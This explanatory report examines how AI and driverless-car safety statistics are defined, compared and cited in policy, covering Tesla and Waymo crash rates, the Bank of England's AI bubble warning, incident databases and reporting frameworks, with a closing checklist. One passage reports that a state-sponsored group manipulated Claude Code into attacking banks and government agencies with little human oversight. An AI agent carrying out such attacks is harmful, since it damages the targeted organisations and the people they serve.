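Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) reports Tesla's claim of seven times fewer major collisions. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, reports that the claim had risen to nine times fewer by November 2026. The claimed reductions, 86% and 89%, are larger than Waymo's 82% but not directly comparable with it, because the two companies measure different things.

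| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who is driving | Software | Software supervised by a person |
| Company's crashes | Any injury, airbag deployment or serious injury | Mainly airbag or similar restraint deployment in the Tesla |
| Human drivers' crashes | The same outcomes | Crashes after which a tow truck removed a vehicle |
| Where people drove | Same cities, without freeways | Whole United States, all roads |
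| Time limit after switching the system off | Not relevant to a driverless trip | Five seconds |

Tesla's comparison counts some crashes for human drivers that it leaves out for its own cars, because a car may need towing even if no airbag deployed. Tesla says it chose the federal tow-away data because their severity came closest to its own definition. But those data also show which crashes involved an airbag deployment. In a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026), a former NHTSA statistician used those crashes to recalculate Tesla's earlier claim that its cars went ten times as far between crashes. The result was about three times as far, which lowers the reduction in crashes per mile from 90% to 67%.

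He did not conclude that the system is three times safer than a human driver. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. Drivers can also switch the system off when traffic becomes difficult. If a driver does this and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD in its own report, though it must still tell NHTSA about the crash if it is serious enough. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla.

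Tesla acknowledges limitations in its national average and says the best comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves. In Tesla's *Article 39*, major collisions were 40% to 69% less common with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This comparison removes the tow-away problem and much of the difference in vehicle age, though people may still use the system mainly on easier roads. Outsiders cannot check, because Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret.

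Mixing definitions can also make Tesla look worse. Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 reported crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average US driver. But the 14 crashes met NHTSA's definition, not Tesla's. Tesla's figure is also an estimate, based on the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars.

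Compulsory reporting does not guarantee complete reports either. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain why some of its crash reports arrived late.

### What crash counts leave out

A driverless car can cause harm without hitting anything. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today, which notes that such delays rarely appear in federal data. If a patient died because of such a delay, Waymo's injury rate would not change. The Waymo cars that entered a closed freeway would also be missing from the federal data unless there was a crash.

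Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo. It includes a crash in which another vehicle runs into a Waymo that stopped unexpectedly, but leaves out one in which a driver swerves around the stopped car and hits someone else. Waymo has a sound reason for this rule, since police records don't list untouched vehicles either, but robotaxis may cause crashes without being touched more often than human drivers do.

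In June 2026, two US senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, blocked emergency vehicles, traffic violations and unplanned stops. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), they argue that the regulator cannot otherwise check companies' safety claims. NHTSA had already declined to collect near misses or mileage because doing so would further burden companies, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considers the present system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

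Researchers could calculate a rate by dividing the number of reports of driverless cars blocking ambulances by the miles the cars drove. They would still have no human benchmark, because police crash records don't show how often ordinary drivers get in an ambulance's way.

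## What policy has built on these figures

Officials who deal with AI in general have even less evidence to work with than road safety regulators do. People can also come to associate a well-known statistic with an official decision that never relied on it.

### The Bank of England and the 95%

In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, warned that share prices of AI companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. Two days after the warning made the news, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) said the MIT study behind the 95% figure had perhaps set off the latest worries about AI, and cited the Bank's warning as a further sign of alarm. A reader could easily conclude that the Bank had relied on the 95% figure.

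The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) mentions neither the figure nor MIT. The committee was mainly concerned about share prices. The five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, more than at any time in 50 years, and US shares were almost as expensive relative to past earnings as at the peak of the dot-com bubble. The committee listed disappointing adoption of AI among the things that could bring prices down. It cited no failure rate for AI pilots, though a reliable one would help in judging that risk.

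The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025), a staff analysis from later that month, doesn't use the 95% either. It reports that 30 companies heavily affected by AI had grown from about 26% of the S&P 500's value in late 2022 to 44%, and that lenders will probably finance much of the coming investment in data centres. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, explained the warning to MPs. He said a very significant increase in revenue lay behind the rise in AI shares, and the danger was that markets expected it to continue.

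The Bank's warning neither depends on the MIT researchers' 95% figure nor supports it.

The OECD's incident database includes the warning. Its entry, *Bank of England Warns of AI-Driven Market Bubble Risk* (2025), classifies the warning as an AI hazard because a bursting bubble could plausibly cause economic harm. Four outlets ran the story under the same headline, but the database's software labelled one of the articles a hazard and the other three "complementary information". If the Bank ever cited a rising number of AI hazards in finance, that number would include its own warning.

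### Two other official uses

At the same hearing, Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, gave two conflicting accounts of a survey figure within an hour or so. He first told the Treasury Committee that, in a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the AI models their firms used. Later he said that about 34% of institutions did *not* fully understand them. Hall had meanwhile said that 46% reported a partial understanding. If all three numbers come from the same survey, Mutton's second statement can't be right, because the 46% with only a partial understanding already exceed 34%. An MP who wrote down only the later answer would have recorded 34% as lacking a full understanding, instead of the 66% implied by the first.

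Incident counts have also been used to argue for better counting. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025), who work at institutes under India's communications and defence ministries, cite rapidly increasing incidents as a reason to standardise reporting. They examine the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 905 in AIAAIC as of May 5, 2024. This use of the numbers is safe because their recommendations rest mostly on defects in the databases, such as having only six data fields in common, and would make sense even if AI had become no more harmful.

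Other uses ask more of the figures. Four inferences are especially tempting.

### A rising count and a rising danger

Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes of automated cars in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5. A legislator who saw only the crash totals might conclude that the cars had become nearly twice as dangerous.

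The mileage for 2025 is a rough estimate, made by scaling up Waymo's published miles using the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The rate falls even if only one of those figures is used, to about 4.4 with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher.

A more serious problem is that Mengesha and colleagues do not adjust for the June 2025 amendment to the reporting rules, which eliminated many reports of minor crashes and most duplicates. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports, so the amendment would have had to remove about 740 of them to explain the whole fall. That is possible, given how many of the earlier crashes were minor.

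So the doubled count does not show that the cars became more dangerous, though the lower rate is not firm evidence that they became safer. To tell whether safety changed, an official would need every company's mileage for both years and a count limited to crashes that were reportable throughout both years, such as those where an airbag deployed.

### The largest category and the most urgent harm

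In the AIAAIC data that Agarwal and Nene examined, media, entertainment, sport and the arts had 193 incidents, more than twice the 86 in the next largest sector, cars. Health care was not among the seven largest sectors. A government that set its priorities by this ranking would put media incidents, such as fake images of celebrities, ahead of medical ones, such as faulty diagnoses.

Such a ranking gives every incident the same weight, so AIAAIC's entry for the day ChatGPT started producing gibberish adds as much to a total as a fatal crash. Agarwal and Nene found it difficult to judge severity from the information in either database, so an official could not easily correct for this.

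The largest category may still be the most urgent. To find out, officials would need to know how severe the incidents were, how many people each one affected, how much of each kind of harm goes unrecorded, and which harms they could prevent. Knowing which harms are growing fastest isn't enough because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a widespread harm can deserve attention sooner than a rare one that is growing faster.

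### Few legal reports and few harms

California's first annual summary could list no critical safety incidents even if AI did serious harm in the state. The law's definition can exclude a lot, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Even under broader duties, the number of known cases can fall while harm grows. Verizon, a US telecoms company, compiles data on cyberattacks from investigators, insurers and police. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it counted 117 data breaches at large financial organisations in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. Across the whole financial sector, breaches rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall at large organisations to noise and to changes in who supplies the data. Most breaches were at organisations of unknown size, so some of those at large organisations may have been counted in that group.

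Nearly all the incidents recorded at large firms were breaches, probably because the firms handled unsuccessful attacks themselves and did not report them. None of these figures measures how many attackers used AI.

A low number of reports would be much better evidence that incidents are rare if inspectors checked a random sample of companies' internal records and found few unreported incidents. Regulators should also publish how many companies and systems the reporting duty covers. For the worst events, zero reports is already some evidence that none occurred, because an AI-assisted attack that killed more than 50 people would be hard to hide, although AI's role in it might be easier to hide.

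### Failed pilots and the technology

According to BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025), the report behind the 95% figure found that companies struggle because of how they use generative AI tools, which often don't fit into people's work. Citing the figure to show that the technology does not work therefore contradicts the report. Staff enthusiastically tried ChatGPT and Copilot while rejecting their employers' systems, as the Law Gazette notes, although both kinds of tool can run on the same underlying model.

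The report also attributes the failures to the tools' inability to learn, but a count of failed pilots can't show whether the cause was a weak model, a badly chosen task or an unwilling department.

*The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), submitted as written evidence to the US Senate Banking Committee, notes that randomised trials, natural experiments and adoption surveys now cover work such as customer support, software development and legal analysis. A trial that gives a tool to some employees at random can show whether it improves their work. It can't show whether the company earns a return, so an official considering a subsidy for AI adoption would also need records of use, costs and savings from the same companies. If the tool helps in the trial but few employees use it afterwards, it would be better to subsidise training than software.

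### Why officials may have to act anyway

Officials sometimes have to act before they know how often a type of incident occurs, and a single verified case is enough to show that it can happen. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its Claude Code tool into attacking financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies with little human involvement. Mengesha and colleagues describe this as the first documented large-scale attack of its kind. The disclosure gave banks reason to check their defences, even without knowing how common such attacks were.

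Counts can also set a lower bound on harm. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases this way, reasoning that actual harm can't be less than recorded harm. Strictly, only genuine, distinct entries count toward that minimum. They argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. That is plausible for chatbots and self-harm, where there are a few verified cases and an estimate in the millions. The argument is weaker for a rare harm, because a handful of duplicates could outnumber the real events.

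Case reports are also better than rates at revealing new problems, because an editor who reads an odd news story might notice a new kind of harm. People have to define a harm before they can estimate how often it occurs, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new ways in which AI does harm.

How much evidence an official needs should depend on the policy measure. An official can reasonably require a warning label or open an inquiry after a few well-documented cases, because both impose little burden and are easy to reverse. Banning a product on the same evidence is harder to defend, particularly if people would turn to something worse. The Bank of England, for example, wanted the financial system to withstand a fall in prices, and Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank was not trying to time the market. For its purpose, the amount investors could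 lose mattered more than the number of AI projects that had failed.

### Remedies and what they cost

The OECD published a common framework for reporting incidents in 2025. The OECD's *Definition of AI Incidents* describes it as a global benchmark that countries can adopt while tailoring their responses to their own laws. It has 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with the European Commission's draft template and a proposal from CSET:

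| | OECD framework | European Commission template | CSET proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | How and where people used it, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted | Product identity, such as serial number and software version | Detailed technical documents |
| The cause | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | What went wrong and the likely cause, with a fuller answer later | Detailed categories from the start |
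| Who suffered harm | Many groups, such as children, businesses and trade unions | Mainly users | |
| Extra details of the harm | | | Whether anyone can remedy it, whether people could have opted out, and how often it occurs |

Agarwal and Nene also want common categories and data fields, though they would give international standards bodies such as the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, a leading role. The burden falls mostly on the people who fill in the forms and the officials who read them. A company seldom knows the cause of a failure in the first few days, so if it has to fill in a long form early, it may guess. Sidhu and colleagues suggest leaving hard questions, such as how many users were harmed, for a later report. Even a perfect form would cover only the cases that somebody reports, and it can't show how often people used the same system without trouble.

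That information has to come mainly from companies. Mengesha and colleagues want data on use from AI providers, much as two US senators want mileage from operators of driverless cars. Companies might object that such figures reveal commercial secrets, and other regulators may share NHTSA's concern about the burden. Sidhu and colleagues also warn of a privacy risk, since attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed names from the data. But regulators don't need anyone's conversations to calculate a rate. Monthly totals by country and age group would be enough for many purposes, if the groups are large.

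Some of this data may already exist. The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models include duties to monitor systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues found that neither specifies how to analyse the results. Agreeing on a method would take less work than creating a new duty to collect data, though companies would still have to publish some of the data.

Keeping fixed, dated copies of databases costs the least. The AI Incident Database already publishes weekly copies, according to Agarwal and Nene. Mengesha and colleagues give the database's size as 1,460 incidents in one appendix and 1,405 in another, because the second number comes from a saved copy. Both can be correct, and readers can check the second against that copy. The OECD monitor is much harder to preserve, since users can download only 100 results at a time. Dated copies also preserve mistakes, so the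 regular quality audits that Agarwal and Nene propose would be a sensible addition. Audits need trained staff, so they cost far more than storage.

Another option is to publish totals under several definitions, as the AI Incident Database already does on a small scale in its charts of CSET's annotations. This would help because an incident listed in one database may not meet another organization's definition. Agarwal and Nene, for example, found an AIAAIC entry about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, and judged that the entry did not meet the OECD's definition. But somebody has to classify every entry under every definition. A language model can do much of that work cheaply, but people must check the doubtful cases. Campaigners and companies could also still quote whichever total they preferred.

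Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data instead of individual reports for harms that are very common or very private. They give non-consensual sexual deepfakes as an example of a harm common enough to show up in a survey. Large samples make surveys expensive. If 1% of people have experienced a harm, researchers need about 9,500 randomly chosen respondents to estimate that share to within 0.2 percentage points. If a harm affects one person in 100,000, a survey of that size would probably include nobody affected. People also can't report harms they don't know about, such as an algorithm unfairly refusing them a loan.

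Surveys can also measure exposure, but their definitions need as much care as definitions of incidents do. Mengesha and colleagues cite one survey in which 35% of US adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support, and another in which 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. The surveys asked about different tools and kinds of use, so the figures don't show that adults rely on AI more than teenagers do.

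### What practitioners asked for

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, 31 by video and 11 in writing. They then sent out a questionnaire, which 44 people answered. Twenty-nine people took part in both, so 57 people participated in total.

Many interviewees relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. In financial services, compliance teams shared news links informally. Government staff said that even a minimum estimate of how common incidents are would help with risk assessments. An EU policy adviser wanted a central source on changing risks to help update the code of practice. Interviewees' most frequent request beyond the project's own aims was for access to more incident data, with ways to filter it.

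In the questionnaire, 40 of the 44 respondents gave one of the top two ratings to the need for better ways to estimate how incidents change over time. Mengesha and colleagues told respondents that answering one question with their method takes one to two hours, and 35 said they would have the time. 42 said they would use somebody else's results if they could trust them. To trust them, they wanted a reproducible method, clear rules for inclusion, open acknowledgement of gaps and consistency over time.

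These answers show that some specialists want better statistics, but they give little information about demand among officials, because only four of the 44 worked in government. Health care and the media were represented in the interviews but not in the questionnaire. The researchers were also asking people about the researchers' own project, and saying that one would use a new tool requires no commitment. Some interviewees, including people who test models before release, had little direct use for the tool.

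Mengesha and colleagues write that respondents found it especially hard to know which risks are increasing, but the reported answers suggest the opposite. On the printed scale, where 1 means very hard and 5 means very easy, 23 of the 44 respondents chose 4 or 5 and only 13 chose 1 or 2. The labels are probably reversed, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

### A checklist before citing a figure

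1. Open the original document and find the figure in it. If a news story links the figure to an official body, check that body's own record too.
2. Write one sentence that states what one unit is, what qualified it for the count, and which place and period it covers. If the source doesn't contain enough information for that sentence, leave the figure out.
3. For a percentage, name the group it is a percentage of, and ask whether the decision concerns the same group.
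4. For a trend, find out whether the definition, the reporting rules or the amount of AI use changed between the two dates.
5. Note the date of the database copy, and cite it with the number.
6. Recalculate the figure under one other reasonable definition. If the conclusion changes, give both results.
7. Match the claim to the evidence. One verified case can show that a harm exists, but a claim that one system or year is more dangerous than another needs a measure of exposure.
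8. Ask what you would do if the figure were half as large or twice as large. If the answer is the same, the case for the policy probably rests on something else, and that is what to cite.
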